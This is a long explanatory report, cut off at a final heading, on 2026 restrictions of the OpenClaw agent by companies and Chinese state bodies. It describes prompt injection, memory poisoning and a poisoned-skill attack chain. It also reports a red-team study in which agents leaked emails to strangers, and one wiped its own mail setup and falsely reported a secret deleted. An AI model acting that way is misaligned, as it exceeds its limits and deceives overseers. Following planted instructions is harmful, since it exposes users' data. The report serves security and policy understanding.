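# How universities and companies restrict AI agents with system-level access

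## What these agents can do on a computer, and why institutions worry

An AI agent with system-level access is software that uses a language model to operate a computer. It reads and changes files, runs commands, browses the web and sends messages with the permissions of the person who runs it. During 2026, many companies, universities and public bodies banned these agents or allowed them only after a review. Most of these rules were a response to OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal assistant that dates from November 2025 and became famous at the end of January 2026.

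A chatbot only produces text, so if it suggests the wrong command for clearing out a folder, nothing happens until a person runs it. OpenClaw runs the command itself, which early users called "AI with hands", according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*.

### How OpenClaw works

The language model usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The user installs a gateway, a program that runs in the background and connects the model to chat apps, files and the command line. Suppose the user sends a WhatsApp message asking for last month's invoices to go to the accountant. The gateway passes the message to the model with stored notes about the user. The model returns an action, perhaps a command that lists the contents of a folder. The gateway runs the command and sends back the output, the model returns another action, and the loop continues until the model signals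 that the job is finished. This process sends some of the user's data off the machine. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, warns that files and emails may reach the model's provider without the user realising it.

The agent has the same privileges as the account that installed it. Unless the user turns on a sandbox (a walled-off area that keeps a program away from the rest of the machine), OpenClaw can open any file the user can, including, as IMDA notes, the keys and login tokens it stores to access the user's other services. OpenClaw's developers confirm in its security documentation that the sandbox is optional and that commands run without approval unless the user tightens the settings. They call that default intentional for a program with one trusted user.

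OpenClaw keeps its memory in ordinary text files. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) lists a long-term memory, daily logs, a profile of the user, and the agent's own operating instructions. The agent can rewrite all of these. The gateway feeds the instructions back to the model on every turn, so a line added to them keeps affecting what the agent does long after the conversation that put it there.

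The agent can also start work without a request. By default, the gateway sends the model a "heartbeat" every 30 minutes, a prompt to go through a checklist and act on anything that needs attention. Users can also schedule jobs for fixed times. An agent could therefore send email with nobody at the keyboard, but Shapira and colleagues found both mechanisms buggy in February 2026, and their agents mostly waited for instructions.

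Skills are add-ons, made of written instructions and often code, that give the agent new abilities, such as managing a calendar or tracking a cryptocurrency wallet. Users find most of them on ClawHub, a public registry where other users submit their work. In an analysis of OpenClaw, Microsoft's security researchers compare installing a skill to installing privileged code, since the skill can do whatever the agent can do.

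### A short history, with five names

Peter Steinberger, the developer who started OpenClaw, described it as a weekend project in the announcement of its current name. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) traced its earlier names through the project's version history. It started on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a relay for WhatsApp messages, and became Clawdis on 3 December and Clawdbot on 4 January 2026. After Anthropic, whose model is called Claude, asked for a change, the project became Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. The earlier names matter to anyone enforcing a rule because older copies and documents use them. Microsoft's detection queries search for three of the project's names.

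By the time it was last renamed, the project had more than 100,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Steinberger reported two million visitors in one week. In mid-February, Steinberger announced a move to OpenAI and a plan to hand the project to an independent foundation (Willison, 2026). Version 2.0 arrived at the end of August with a rebuilt browser app and sessions that several people can share (Pogorelec, 2026, *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*).

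### Where the security boundary moved

Companies have run automation with powerful credentials for decades, and their security teams know how to protect it. The usual script is code that somebody wrote in advance. It may process hostile data, but unless it has a bug, the data does not change what the script does. An agent lacks that separation: the text it reads helps decide its next action, and it can fetch new code while it runs. Microsoft concludes that the environment in which the agent runs has become the boundary to defend, and divides that boundary into three parts:

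- Identity is the set of tokens and accounts with which the agent does its work, such as access to a mailbox, a code repository or a cloud service.
- Execution covers the tools that change something: files, the command line, infrastructure, outgoing messages.
- Persistence means the ways in which a change survives from one run to the next, through settings, stored tasks or schedules.

An intruder who takes over a chatbot conversation controls only that conversation, but one who takes over an agent with all three capabilities can act as the user and continue doing so over time.

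Microsoft describes two ways an attacker can take advantage of an agent. The first is a malicious skill, which carries the familiar risk of running software from strangers. The second is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. Language models take in the user's request and the contents of a web page as the same kind of text, and nobody has found a dependable way to make them obey only the request. The developers of OpenClaw write that the problem "is not solved" and that it arises even if only the owner can message the agent, because the hostile text can be in any document or search result. Shared feeds increase the risk, and Microsoft points out that one malicious post on Moltbook, a social network on which agents post and read, can reach many agents at once. Shapira and colleagues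 report that Moltbook gained 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks.

Prompt injection is more dangerous when an agent has memory, because an attacker can plant instructions in the agent's stored notes that still take effect after a restart. IMDA calls this memory poisoning. The attacker can also split the instructions across several notes. In IMDA's example, the attacker plants one note with an instruction to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and another with an instruction to copy any such collection to an outside backup. When somebody asks for a financial report weeks later, the agent copies the data outside the organization. A reviewer who checked either note alone would probably have approved it, because each looks like a reasonable office practice.

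### One poisoned skill, from upload to lasting control

Microsoft describes, in five steps, how an attack using a malicious skill could plausibly unfold. The sequence is not based on a single incident, but other researchers have documented most of its parts.

An attacker uploads a malicious skill to ClawHub, often disguised as a useful tool, and either promotes it or waits for people to find it by searching. A developer then installs it because it seems to fit the task at hand. In a permissive setup, the agent may install the skill itself without human approval.

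The skill now has access to the agent's state, which is what the attacker wanted. That state includes tokens, saved credentials, transcripts of past conversations and the files that steer the agent's future runs. In the fourth step, the attacker uses the tokens to act through the normal interfaces of the mail system or cloud service, where the actions appear as permitted activity under a valid login. Microsoft observes that such activity often resembles legitimate automation. This step is probably the most worrying for a security team, since there may be no suspicious program left to find.

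The last stage is persistence, in which the attacker changes a setting, adds a scheduled task or leaves a tool permanently approved to keep control without further malware. Deleting the skill may not end that control. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described early ClawHub campaigns in which scheduled jobs kept the attacker's connection alive after the user removed the skill.

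### What people have counted

The most solid early figures are for malicious skills. Koi Security, a security company, examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the start of February 2026 and found 341 malicious ones. According to SC Media, 335 of those seemed to belong to one campaign. By 16 February the count had risen to 824, but PolySwarm, a malware-analysis company, reported that the registry had meanwhile grown to more than 10,700 skills. The malicious share therefore fell from about 12% to just under 8%. Another security company, Bitdefender, put it at around 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks. The share varies with the sample and the date, but all of these figures are alarming for a registry of code that runs with the user's own permissions. None of them measures how many people installed the malicious skills. The companies that did the counting also sell protection (Koi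 now belongs to Palo Alto Networks), which is a reason to check their counts against the total number of skills, but hardly a reason to dismiss what they found.

ClawHub responded by screening skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, and with a scanner called ClawScan. Unit 42 checked the registry between February and May and still found five unblocked malicious skills, two of which delivered password-stealing software for Macs. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts, and in June ClawHub added screening by NVIDIA. The filters also flag some skills by mistake, and Steinberger wrote on the OpenClaw blog that the team closed about 460 appeals from authors over such errors in one month.

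CVEfeed, which tracks the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, listed 244 entries (CVEs) for OpenClaw itself, the latest from 8 April 2026. By late April, IMDA reported more than 400, using a different tracker, OpenCVE. Over 100 of those were rated "high" and over 10 "critical", the grade for flaws that let a remote attacker take full control without logging in. An undated tally by Radical Notion, presumably from later in the year, lists 227 high and 24 critical.

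Steinberger thinks such totals mislead. In the same OpenClaw post, he says the project received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, of which the maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports marked critical, they published 14. Many of the rest, he says, only described the agent running commands, which it is designed to do. He has a point about the number of reports, since a famous project attracts people who want credit for a CVE. But IMDA wasn't counting the rejected reports. Its figure of "over 10" fits the 14 published critical flaws, and 535 valid reports in 110 days is nearly five a day.

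CVE counts also leave out much of what an institution has to fear from an agent that reads outside email. OpenClaw's maintainers usually close reports of prompt injection that don't also get past a boundary such as a login or the sandbox, because they consider the program to be working as designed. That is a defensible policy for a bug tracker, but it makes the CVE total an incomplete measure of the risk. However, neither CVEfeed nor Radical Notion shows any OpenClaw flaw in the catalogue of vulnerabilities with known exploitation kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and the attackers researchers have caught were uploading skills.

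The least reliable numbers are counts of installations that anyone on the internet can reach. Clawspiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) reports about 245,000 in connection with four flaws that the security company Cyera disclosed in April and the maintainers have since fixed. Clawspiral is an anonymous site, so its figure deserves caution. Published counts also differ because people start and stop these servers daily, scanners identify the program by different signs, and some counts include machines that respond but require a password. A reachable server has not necessarily been hijacked. By default the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, so the owners of most exposed copies changed a setting or put the gateway behind another server, perhaps without understanding the consequence.

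The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a flaw that let a malicious web page take over a copy of OpenClaw even when it accepted connections only from its own computer. The attack worked because the user's browser made the connection from that same computer. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, shortly before it was disclosed on 3 February.

The maintainers have fixed a lot since then, and by late April the project had released more than 100 updates. Trail of Bits, a respected security firm, then audited the code under an OpenAI programme and confirmed 24 flaws, 2 of them high-severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The maintainers fixed all the ones they could act on. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) records another high-severity flaw, a missing permission check in the Slack connection,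 from 26 September. Some of the exposure also comes from design choices that patches won't change. Version 2.0 added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, and it stores secrets on disk without encryption, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register.

### Agents that obeyed strangers

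*Agents of Chaos* is the study people cite most often for the claim that these agents take orders from the wrong people. In February 2026, researchers from Northeastern University, Harvard, MIT and about ten other institutions set up six OpenClaw agents. Each agent had an owner, an email account, a place on a Discord chat server and its own virtual machine (a simulated computer, separate from anyone's laptop). Four ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them by any method they could think of.

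The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, as long as the requests didn't look openly harmful. A researcher complained to an agent named Ash about lost emails, said that time was running out, and asked for a table of everything since the day before. Ash produced 124 records with senders and subject lines, nearly all of them unrelated to the person asking. After another request, it supplied the full text of nine emails. Another agent, Jarvis, managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted a fictional owner's Social Security number, bank account and medical details. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but when a stranger asked for the whole email containing it, Jarvis sent the email with nothing removed.

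A third case shows that supervising an agent by reading its reports is risky, because the reports can be wrong. A non-owner persuaded Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its own mail setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner checked the mailbox at the email provider and found the message still there.

The attacks did not always work. Shapira and colleagues describe agents that refused to help forge an email or tamper with data, and that resisted some attempts at manipulation. They say they were not estimating how often agents fail. A single example from a staged test like this one is enough to prove that a failure is possible. The test cannot give a failure rate, because twenty experts were trying to cause trouble, which is very unlike a normal fortnight in an office, and because both the program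 and the models have changed since February.

On the OpenClaw blog, Steinberger complains that the researchers switched off the guardrails, gave the agents administrator rights and broad command-line access, ran them without a sandbox, and presented the result as what ordinary users get. He is about half right. Agents don't have administrator rights by default, and OpenClaw normally ignores private messages from unknown senders until the owner approves them. But according to the project's own documentation from May, the sandbox is off and commands run without approval unless the user changes the settings. The researchers also disclose their setup in the paper.

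The two sides hardly disagree on the central finding. Steinberger writes that OpenClaw is for one trusted person per agent, and that anyone who shares an agent also shares its access. The September version of the OpenClaw security pages also allows use by a team whose members trust each other, but still rules out use among people who do not. This limit is sensible for a private user, but in a workplace, an employee who connects an agent to a busy Slack channel may give everyone in it access to their files and accounts. IMDA warns of this risk.

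### The controls institutions already had

Four ordinary security terms recur in institutions' rules. A managed device is a computer or phone that the institution owns or administers centrally, so its IT staff decide what runs there. Endpoint detection and response, or EDR, is security software on each computer that records what programs do and can raise an alert or stop them. An allow-list is a list of permitted programs, with everything else blocked by default. Data classification means grading an institution's data by sensitivity, from public web pages to, say, medical records. The grade determines which tools may be used with the data.

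Microsoft advises against running OpenClaw on an ordinary work computer, and it maps its advice for those who do so anyway onto controls much like these. How well the controls work depends on which device the agent runs on. A strict allow-list on a managed device should prevent OpenClaw from starting, but many universities and software companies find such a list impractical because their staff install new tools every week. On those machines, EDR can show that the agent is running but has more difficulty distinguishing its actions from the user's. A personal laptop may have neither control, yet an agent on it can hold a valid token for the user's work mailbox. In that case, the institution can only set a rule about which accounts and grades of data people may connect to an agent, and rely on them to follow it.

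## The first company bans, January and February 2026

Companies began to ban OpenClaw in the last week of January 2026, before most of the evidence against it was public. Koi Security had not yet reported its count of malicious skills, and the flaw that let a web page take over a copy of the program was not made public until 3 February. The first executives to act banned OpenClaw mainly because of what it could do on a computer.

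### Massive and Valere

Massive pays people to share their home internet connections and sells its clients access to the web through them. According to Wired, whose February reporting is the main source on the earliest bans, the start-up warned its 20 employees about the program on 26 January, before any of them had installed it. The program was still called Clawdbot at the time.

Jason Grad, Massive's founder, explained the decision on a podcast, This Week in Startups' *When Will Openclaw go Mainstream?* (2026). On the day he first saw OpenClaw, he told the whole company to keep it off work machines, "because I knew there would be so much temptation". He argued that silly mistakes, such as an employee clicking the wrong link in an email, can seriously harm a company, but he didn't point to a particular flaw in OpenClaw. Installing it creates more opportunities for such mistakes, because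 the user gives a collection of passwords to software in early testing and lets it act. Grad didn't mention a penalty for breaking the rule, and with only 20 people in the company, he probably didn't need one.

He also described the ban as a first step. Massive's approach is to shut down anything risky, investigate it, and then work out what everyone may do. The investigation must have been quick, because on the same podcast, on 19 February, Grad showed a video of his own OpenClaw agent at work. It searched Google for people who post about OpenClaw on TikTok and X, sorted them by number of followers, and produced a report for Massive's marketing team. The agent searched using ClawPod, a skill that Massive had by then released on ClawHub. Massive advertises ClawPod as a way for agents to get past websites' blocks on automated visitors.

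Grad didn't say which machine he used, so the demonstration may have complied with the rule about work machines. But 24 days after warning its staff about OpenClaw, Massive was seeking OpenClaw's users as customers. Anyone who cites Massive as a company that banned the program should probably mention that too.

Valere, a software consultancy, strictly banned OpenClaw after an employee posted about it on 29 January, according to Wired. Within weeks, the company made an exception for a test. *What Valere’s 60-Day Experiment Will Reveal About AI Agent Security*, a post by NexGenData, reports that Valere gave a team access to OpenClaw and 60 days to work out how to make it safe for business use. The rest of the post speculates about what the team would find, and does not establish whether Valere ever lifted the ban.

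### One team at Meta

The restriction at Meta was small, although the company's name drew the headlines. An anonymous Meta executive told Wired that he had recently instructed his team to keep OpenClaw off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Hills's *Meta and Other Tech Firms Restrict OpenClaw Use Amid Mounting Security Fears* gives his reason as concern that the program could cause a privacy breach in a secure environment.

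OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) reports that "major tech companies, including Meta" have banned the program. The entry comes from the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and is labeled "AI generated". The anonymous executive who spoke to Wired described a restriction only on his own team's laptops, in a company with tens of thousands of employees. His account doesn't establish a company-wide rule, and "Meta bans OpenClaw" misstates it.

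The rule was narrow but severe, and it is the only one of these early restrictions with a reported threat of dismissal. It referred to "regular" work laptops, which leaves room for a separate test machine, whether or not the executive meant it to.

### Naver, Kakao and Karrot

In South Korea the restrictions covered whole companies. Seo (2026) reported in *AI Freely Controls Computers* on 9 February that the technology firms Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had recently notified their employees, including developers, of restrictions on OpenClaw. Naver runs the country's leading search engine, Kakao runs the messaging app KakaoTalk, and Danggeun is a neighbourhood marketplace known abroad as Karrot.

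Kakao is the only one of the three companies that Seo quotes. A representative said it had restricted OpenClaw "on our internal network and work devices" to protect its information assets. The device restriction covers a developer who installs OpenClaw on a company laptop, and the network restriction also covers one who connects a personal laptop at the office. Neither clearly covers a personal laptop at home that logs in to a work account over the public internet, although Kakao may well have other rules for that.

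The reports give fewer details about the other two companies. According to BizHankook's *'AI-Focused' Naver and Kakao*, Naver issued a ban, while Danggeun blocked access to both OpenClaw and Moltbook, the social network for agents. BizHankook says the companies acted because they judged their own defences too weak to control an agent with access to internal systems. It cites a warning from the network company Cisco that such an agent could open hidden channels for leaks, which the usual software for catching outgoing confidential data would struggle to detect. None of the Korean reports mentions a penalty or a way for employees to request an exception.

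They also don't describe a breach at any of the three companies. OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks and Data Exposure* (2026), another AI-generated entry, can easily give the impression that there was one, because it attributes "incidents of data exposure" to the agent's ability to control computers. Asia Business Daily's *AI Agent "Opeunkeullo" That Operates Your PC For You* mentions exposed keys and stolen personal data, but as reports about the program in general. ("Opeunkeullo" is the Korean spelling of OpenClaw in Latin letters.) On this evidence, the Korean bans were precautions, like Massive's.

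The Korean press compared the OpenClaw notices to the restrictions on DeepSeek, the Chinese AI model that many companies and public bodies blocked in early 2025. Seo calls them the first formal company bans on a specific AI tool in Korea since then. The comparison is imperfect because OpenClaw can also fetch files whose contents no employee has typed or pasted in.

Kim Sunghoon, chief executive of the Korean AI company Upstage, wrote that he felt "surprise, fear, and excitement" after a week with OpenClaw. He urged people to be cautious but to "test and build as much as we can". Asia Business Daily found that the Mac mini, a small Apple computer that people were buying to run the agent, was out of stock at the major Korean online shops.

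### What CloudOne Digital told its staff

Most of these companies' rules are public only as a sentence or two in the press, but CloudOne Digital put its whole directive online. The directive, titled *Company-Wide Security Alert*, has no date, but it uses the name OpenClaw, so the company can't have issued it before the last days of January.

The directive applies to "OpenClaw, Moltbook, Moltbot, Clawdbot, or any related/associated tools". CloudOne Digital lists Moltbook by mistake, treating it as another name for the agent. The mistake does little harm, because a company that bans the agent would also want to keep it off Moltbook.

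The phrase "any related/associated tools" is harder to apply. The host of Grad's podcast could already name PicoBot, NanoClaw and NanoBot as alternatives to OpenClaw, and the phrase presumably covers those. Employees who wanted to comply would have to ask whether it also covers a large vendor's coding agent, since that too reads files and runs commands.

The first of three prohibitions bars anyone from installing or using the tools on a CloudOne Digital device or in any environment the company manages, including servers.

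The second deals with personal machines. An employee may not connect a personal device that runs OpenClaw to the company's VPN (the encrypted link into its network), its Wi-Fi, its internal tools or any app that uses the company login. Employees also may not pair the agent with a company device or let it control one remotely. They can still run OpenClaw at home, but they cannot use that machine for work. For somebody who owns one laptop and answers work messages on it in the evening, that comes close to a complete ban.

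The third prohibition covers company data "of any kind", wherever the agent is running. CloudOne Digital's list includes source code, customer data, meeting notes, support tickets, credentials, screenshots and logs. Staff may not paste any of it into a prompt or link the agent to company email, calendars, file stores or a browser in which they have signed in to a company service. The browser rule is probably the most useful line in the document, because an agent that controls a browser can read work email the user has open in a tab without needing a password of its own. It closes the gap that Kakao's published wording seems to leave.

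"Of any kind" also means that CloudOne Digital applies the same rule to all its data, whether a roadmap or a customer's records. This is stricter than it needs to be but reasonable in an emergency notice, because employees don't have to judge how sensitive a document is before deciding whether the agent may see it.

People who had already tried one of the tools, "even briefly", had to disconnect it from all accounts and services immediately, then tell the security or IT team, which would replace tokens and keys, check the device and review who had access to what. Both steps are necessary because a token that an attacker has already copied keeps working after the agent is disconnected, until somebody cancels it. CloudOne Digital doesn't ask employees to uninstall the program or wipe the machine themselves, perhaps deliberately, since an IT team would want to see what the agent had been doing.

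The directive contains no threat and offers people help with "safe remediation", which looks wiser than the Meta executive's approach. An employee who had installed OpenClaw a week before being warned that it could get them fired would have an obvious reason to delete it and keep quiet, and then nobody would replace the keys. Because the program's damage can outlast its removal, a company should care more about getting employees to report installations than about punishing them. This argument rests on incentives, though, and there is no data here on how many employees came forward.

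The directive has no procedure for exceptions, no review date, and no named person who could permit a test. Detection and blocking would follow "as appropriate", so on the day the directive went out, the ban depended on people reading it and following it.

### Gartner's advice

Around the same time, Gartner, a research firm that advises large companies on technology, called OpenClaw's risks "unacceptable" and its design "insecure by default", according to Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026). CSO Online's *What CISOs need to know about the OpenClaw security nightmare* (2026), an article for chief information security officers, gives Gartner's reasons. The firm pointed to flaws that let an attacker run code on the machine within hours of deployment, the risk of malicious skills on ClawHub, and credentials that the program stores as plain text.

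CSO Online lists four steps that Gartner told companies to take:

- Block OpenClaw downloads and traffic immediately, both to prevent secret installations and to identify users who try to get around the block.
- Immediately replace any company credentials that OpenClaw has accessed.
- Allow the program only in isolation, on virtual machines outside the live business systems, with throwaway credentials.
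- Prohibit skills that nobody has vetted.

This advice amounts to blocking OpenClaw on ordinary work laptops, but its last two steps apply only to companies that let somebody run the program. Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, was stricter. Although he was looking forward to trying OpenClaw himself that weekend, he told CSO Online that companies should prohibit it altogether because "there is no security model".

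Gartner had taken a harder line on a related product in its December 2025 report, *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. Thurrott's *Gartner* quotes its instruction that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future". Gartner defines an AI browser as one that has a sidebar that can summarise the page on the screen and answer questions about it, and that can also act for the user, for example by completing a task on a website that requires a login. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are examples.

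Most of Gartner's reasons would apply almost unchanged to OpenClaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists prompt injection, stolen credentials, confidential data that ends up with an outside AI service, and default settings that put convenience before security. Gartner also warned that the agent might misread a request and book the wrong flights at the company's expense, or that an employee might tell the browser to complete compulsory security training for them. Gartner thought it would take "years, not months" to understand the risks, and that companies with little tolerance for risk might have to keep their blocks for longer.

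HKU's *Gartner* (2025), a notice from the University of Hong Kong's data protection office, passed the advice on in mid-December.

Taken literally, Gartner's advice to block AI browsers was close to unworkable. Thurrott points out that Microsoft Edge, which comes free with Windows, already met Gartner's definition, and that Google was adding similar abilities to Chrome. A company that blocked every AI browser would soon have had few browsers left to use. OpenClaw is much easier to ban because it is one program that somebody has to install on purpose. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, which sells security training, objected to Gartner's advice for a different reason. He told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans "are rarely sustainable long-term strategies" and preferred to assess the AI service behind each browser.

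### Companies that managed without a ban

Some companies saw no need for a special rule. Wired describes one that relied on an allow-list of about 15 programs. The list blocked everything else, including OpenClaw, so the company didn't need a separate ban or have to keep up with the program's name changes. This approach suits companies whose employees can do their jobs with so few programs.

An allow-list also covers only the computers it runs on. By February, according to Security Boulevard, Tencent Cloud, DigitalOcean and Alibaba Cloud offered one-click installation of OpenClaw on rented servers. An employee could set up an agent there and connect it to a work account without installing a forbidden program on a work laptop. To prevent that, a company has to control which outside services can connect to its accounts, or have a data rule like CloudOne Digital's.

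Dubrink, another company in Wired's report, bought a separate machine for OpenClaw. This is a physical version of Gartner's third step, and people with very different attitudes to the program recommend something similar. Matthew Berman, a YouTuber who teaches people to use OpenClaw, said on This Week in Startups that he keeps it on a MacBook Air that he wiped first. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher who published some of the early attacks on OpenClaw and became its security adviser on 4 February, gives similar advice in Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*. He considers the program acceptable for experiments if it has its own machine, email address and credentials, and its owner tells it only what it needs to know. He would "by no means" give it unlimited access to his own business, which makes it hard to call the company bans an overreaction.

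An agent on a separate machine can't see the company's mail, files or calendar, so it can't do most of what made people want one. Dubrink's purchase is useful for finding out how OpenClaw behaves, but it doesn't give staff an assistant for their work.

UiPath, which makes software for automating office work, sought a compromise by putting together a version of OpenClaw with safer settings. In *Safer defaults for enterprise OpenClaw deployments*, the company writes that it "didn't want to stifle experimentation" and mentions that people might install the program without telling anyone. Its first complaint about the original is that the gateway can read and change far more of the computer than it needs to. UiPath also objects that the program leaves little or no record of the agent's actions for investigators to use after an incident.

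Ryan Yannelli, the founder of NextVisit, which makes clinical documentation software for psychiatrists, decided what agents could access based on whose data it was. On the podcast with Grad, Yannelli said he would give an agent access to any of his own data, and he lets one monitor his diabetes, but he is "very guarded" about other people's data and would not risk patients' records. He also uses OpenClaw for business jobs such as weekly recaps and issue tracking. His principle is good and easy to remember, but it is harder to apply to a mailbox, because nearly every message contains somebody else's data.

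### Later moves

Naver has since given its engineers a different agent, Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic reports that Naver deployed it across its entire engineering organisation, where thousands of people now use it. Like OpenClaw, Claude Code reads and changes files and runs commands, so Naver evidently doesn't object to system-level access as such. But Claude Code has an identifiable supplier and a narrower job than OpenClaw, and the company chose it. Its availability probably makes the OpenClaw ban easier to live with, since Naver developers who want an agent no longer have to use one secretly.

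At the end of April, less than three months after the notice to its staff, Kakao announced that its customers could connect OpenClaw to PlayMCP, a platform that links AI programs to outside tools. According to DigitalToday, the user agrees to share data, generates a connection prompt, and pastes it into the chat with the agent. The prompt relies on a one-time token that expires after ten minutes, so a stolen copy soon becomes useless, and the user can cut the connection from a settings menu. Once connected, the agent can use Kakao's calendar, maps, gift shop and music service, as well as the chat that KakaoTalk users keep with themselves.

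The announcement applies to customers and doesn't change the rule for employees. The two positions are compatible because a customer's agent runs on the customer's computer and reaches the customer's own account, whereas an employee's agent could reach everyone's. It is still slightly awkward for a company to ban the program from its own laptops as too dangerous while showing customers how to connect it to their calendars.

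Gartner's emphasis has also shifted. In January it advised everyone to block OpenClaw downloads, though it allowed for use on isolated machines. On 11 May it held a Chinese-language webinar on the risks of agents and how to defend against them, *AI智能体与OpenClaw的安全风险与防御策略* (2026), with "how to use OpenClaw safely" as one of three topics. Gartner explains that more companies are trying out agents and that employees are pressing harder for OpenClaw in particular. Another topic is how to sort agents by how much they can do on their own and how much data they can reach, so that a company can match its defences to the risk.

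## China's restrictions on state bodies, banks and universities, March 2026

In March 2026, Chinese government agencies, state-owned companies, banks and universities began telling staff either not to install OpenClaw or to ask first. These restrictions probably covered far more people than the company bans of the previous weeks. At the time, several Chinese cities were still offering businesses money to build on the program.

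### Queues, subsidies and an early warning

Chinese users call OpenClaw "the lobster", after its logo, and call running a copy "raising a lobster". Fortune (2026) reports that nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's Shenzhen headquarters on a Friday in March, where engineers from its cloud unit were installing the program on the laptops of students, retirees and office workers.

Local governments also moved to support OpenClaw with subsidies. Liao and Chen (2026), in *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*, report that a high-tech zone in Hefei offered OpenClaw projects up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in vouchers for computing power. They put the maximum subsidy in Shenzhen's Longgang district at 4 million yuan. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* puts it at 2 million yuan and says the policy was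 still a draft open for public comment.

Some officials were using OpenClaw themselves. Reuters reported that Shenzhen's Futian district had built an OpenClaw agent for civil servants' work, and that thousands of people attended a training session run by a research centre under the city's health commission. The local policies all cited "AI plus", Beijing's plan to spread AI throughout the economy.

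The first official warning came in early February. According to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns*, the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that badly configured copies of OpenClaw could expose systems to attacks and data breaches. The queue at Tencent formed about a month later, so the warning evidently didn't deter many people.

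### What the authorities published

On 10 March the National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China (CNCERT), which works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued a public alert about OpenClaw (Trivium China, *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy*, 2026). CNCERT objected to OpenClaw's weak default settings and warned of prompt injection, malicious skills and misunderstood commands that delete important email. It said that improper use had already caused serious security risks, but the examples in Liao and Chen's account describe possible harms rather than breaches at named organisations.

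The next day the National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published "six dos and six don'ts". The full text is in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026). Most of it is ordinary security advice. It tells users to install the latest official version, keep the agent off the public internet, avoid running it from an administrator account and leave detailed logs on. Users should also refuse any skill that asks them to download a ZIP file, run a script or enter a password. The NVDB also tells users not to let the agent read untrusted documents, which is close to impossible if the agent handles email.

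For offices, the NVDB recommends a separate section of the network, security tests before deployment and complete logs. It allows OpenClaw agents on internal networks only with approval. For financial trading, it asks for human review of key operations and an emergency stop in case an agent starts placing orders out of control. It also names party and government bodies among the users who can protect themselves with antivirus software. The public guidance alone suggests that a bank or a ministry could run OpenClaw if it took enough care.

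A stricter advisory for industrial companies, also published by Huanqiu, says that in principle they must not give OpenClaw any system-level permissions, because a wrong command could stop a production line or damage equipment. Most of what people install OpenClaw for requires those permissions.

At its annual technology conference on 11 March, the People's Bank of China, the country's central bank, called for AI in finance to be managed in a "proactive yet prudent, safe and orderly" way, according to Tom's Hardware. The statement was about AI in general and did not prohibit OpenClaw, so some headlines overstate it.

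### The notices nobody has published

The actual bans were in internal notices, and the public knows about them only from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Bloomberg broke the story on 11 March, in a report reprinted as The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Its sources said that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices in recent days. The restrictions they described varied a good deal:

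- Many notices warned staff against installing OpenClaw on office devices.
- Several recipients had to tell their superiors about copies they had already installed, for security checks and possible removal.
- Certain employees, including some at state-run banks, could not install it on office computers or on personal phones that used the employer's network.
- One person said the ban extended to the families of military personnel.
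- Other notices required only prior approval.

One source told Reuters that regulators had instructed staff at state-owned enterprises not to deploy OpenClaw, in some cases even on personal devices. A second source worked at a government agency that had not banned the program but had advised staff against installing it. Several banking professionals told Liao and Chen that internal bank networks strictly restrict tools like OpenClaw, although some brokerages had begun experimenting with it to organise data and write reports.

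The notices almost certainly exist, since three news organisations heard similar accounts from people inside these institutions. How widely they apply is much less certain. Reuters wrote that this was unclear, and the claim about military families depends on a single person. Tom's Hardware ran the headline "China bans OpenClaw from government computers", which presents a mixture of bans, warnings and approval rules as one national order that nobody has produced.

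The reports also omit which regulator issued the instructions, which official can approve a request and what the penalty is for ignoring the rule. The industry ministry and the commission that oversees state-owned companies did not reply to Bloomberg's questions.

The instruction to declare existing copies is probably the most useful part because, as at CloudOne Digital, somebody has to replace the keys the agent has used. The rule about phones has the same kind of gap as Kakao's network restriction. It would not cover a phone on mobile data, though the stricter version that Reuters heard about might.

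A ministry can consistently publish advice on using agents carefully while regulators tell the most sensitive institutions to avoid them. Bloomberg points to another motive, Xi Jinping's long-standing treatment of data as a matter of national security. A leak from a state bank would worry Beijing for reasons that don't apply to a start-up in Wuxi. But because the rules are secret, companies outside the state sector can't learn from them.

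### What the universities ordered

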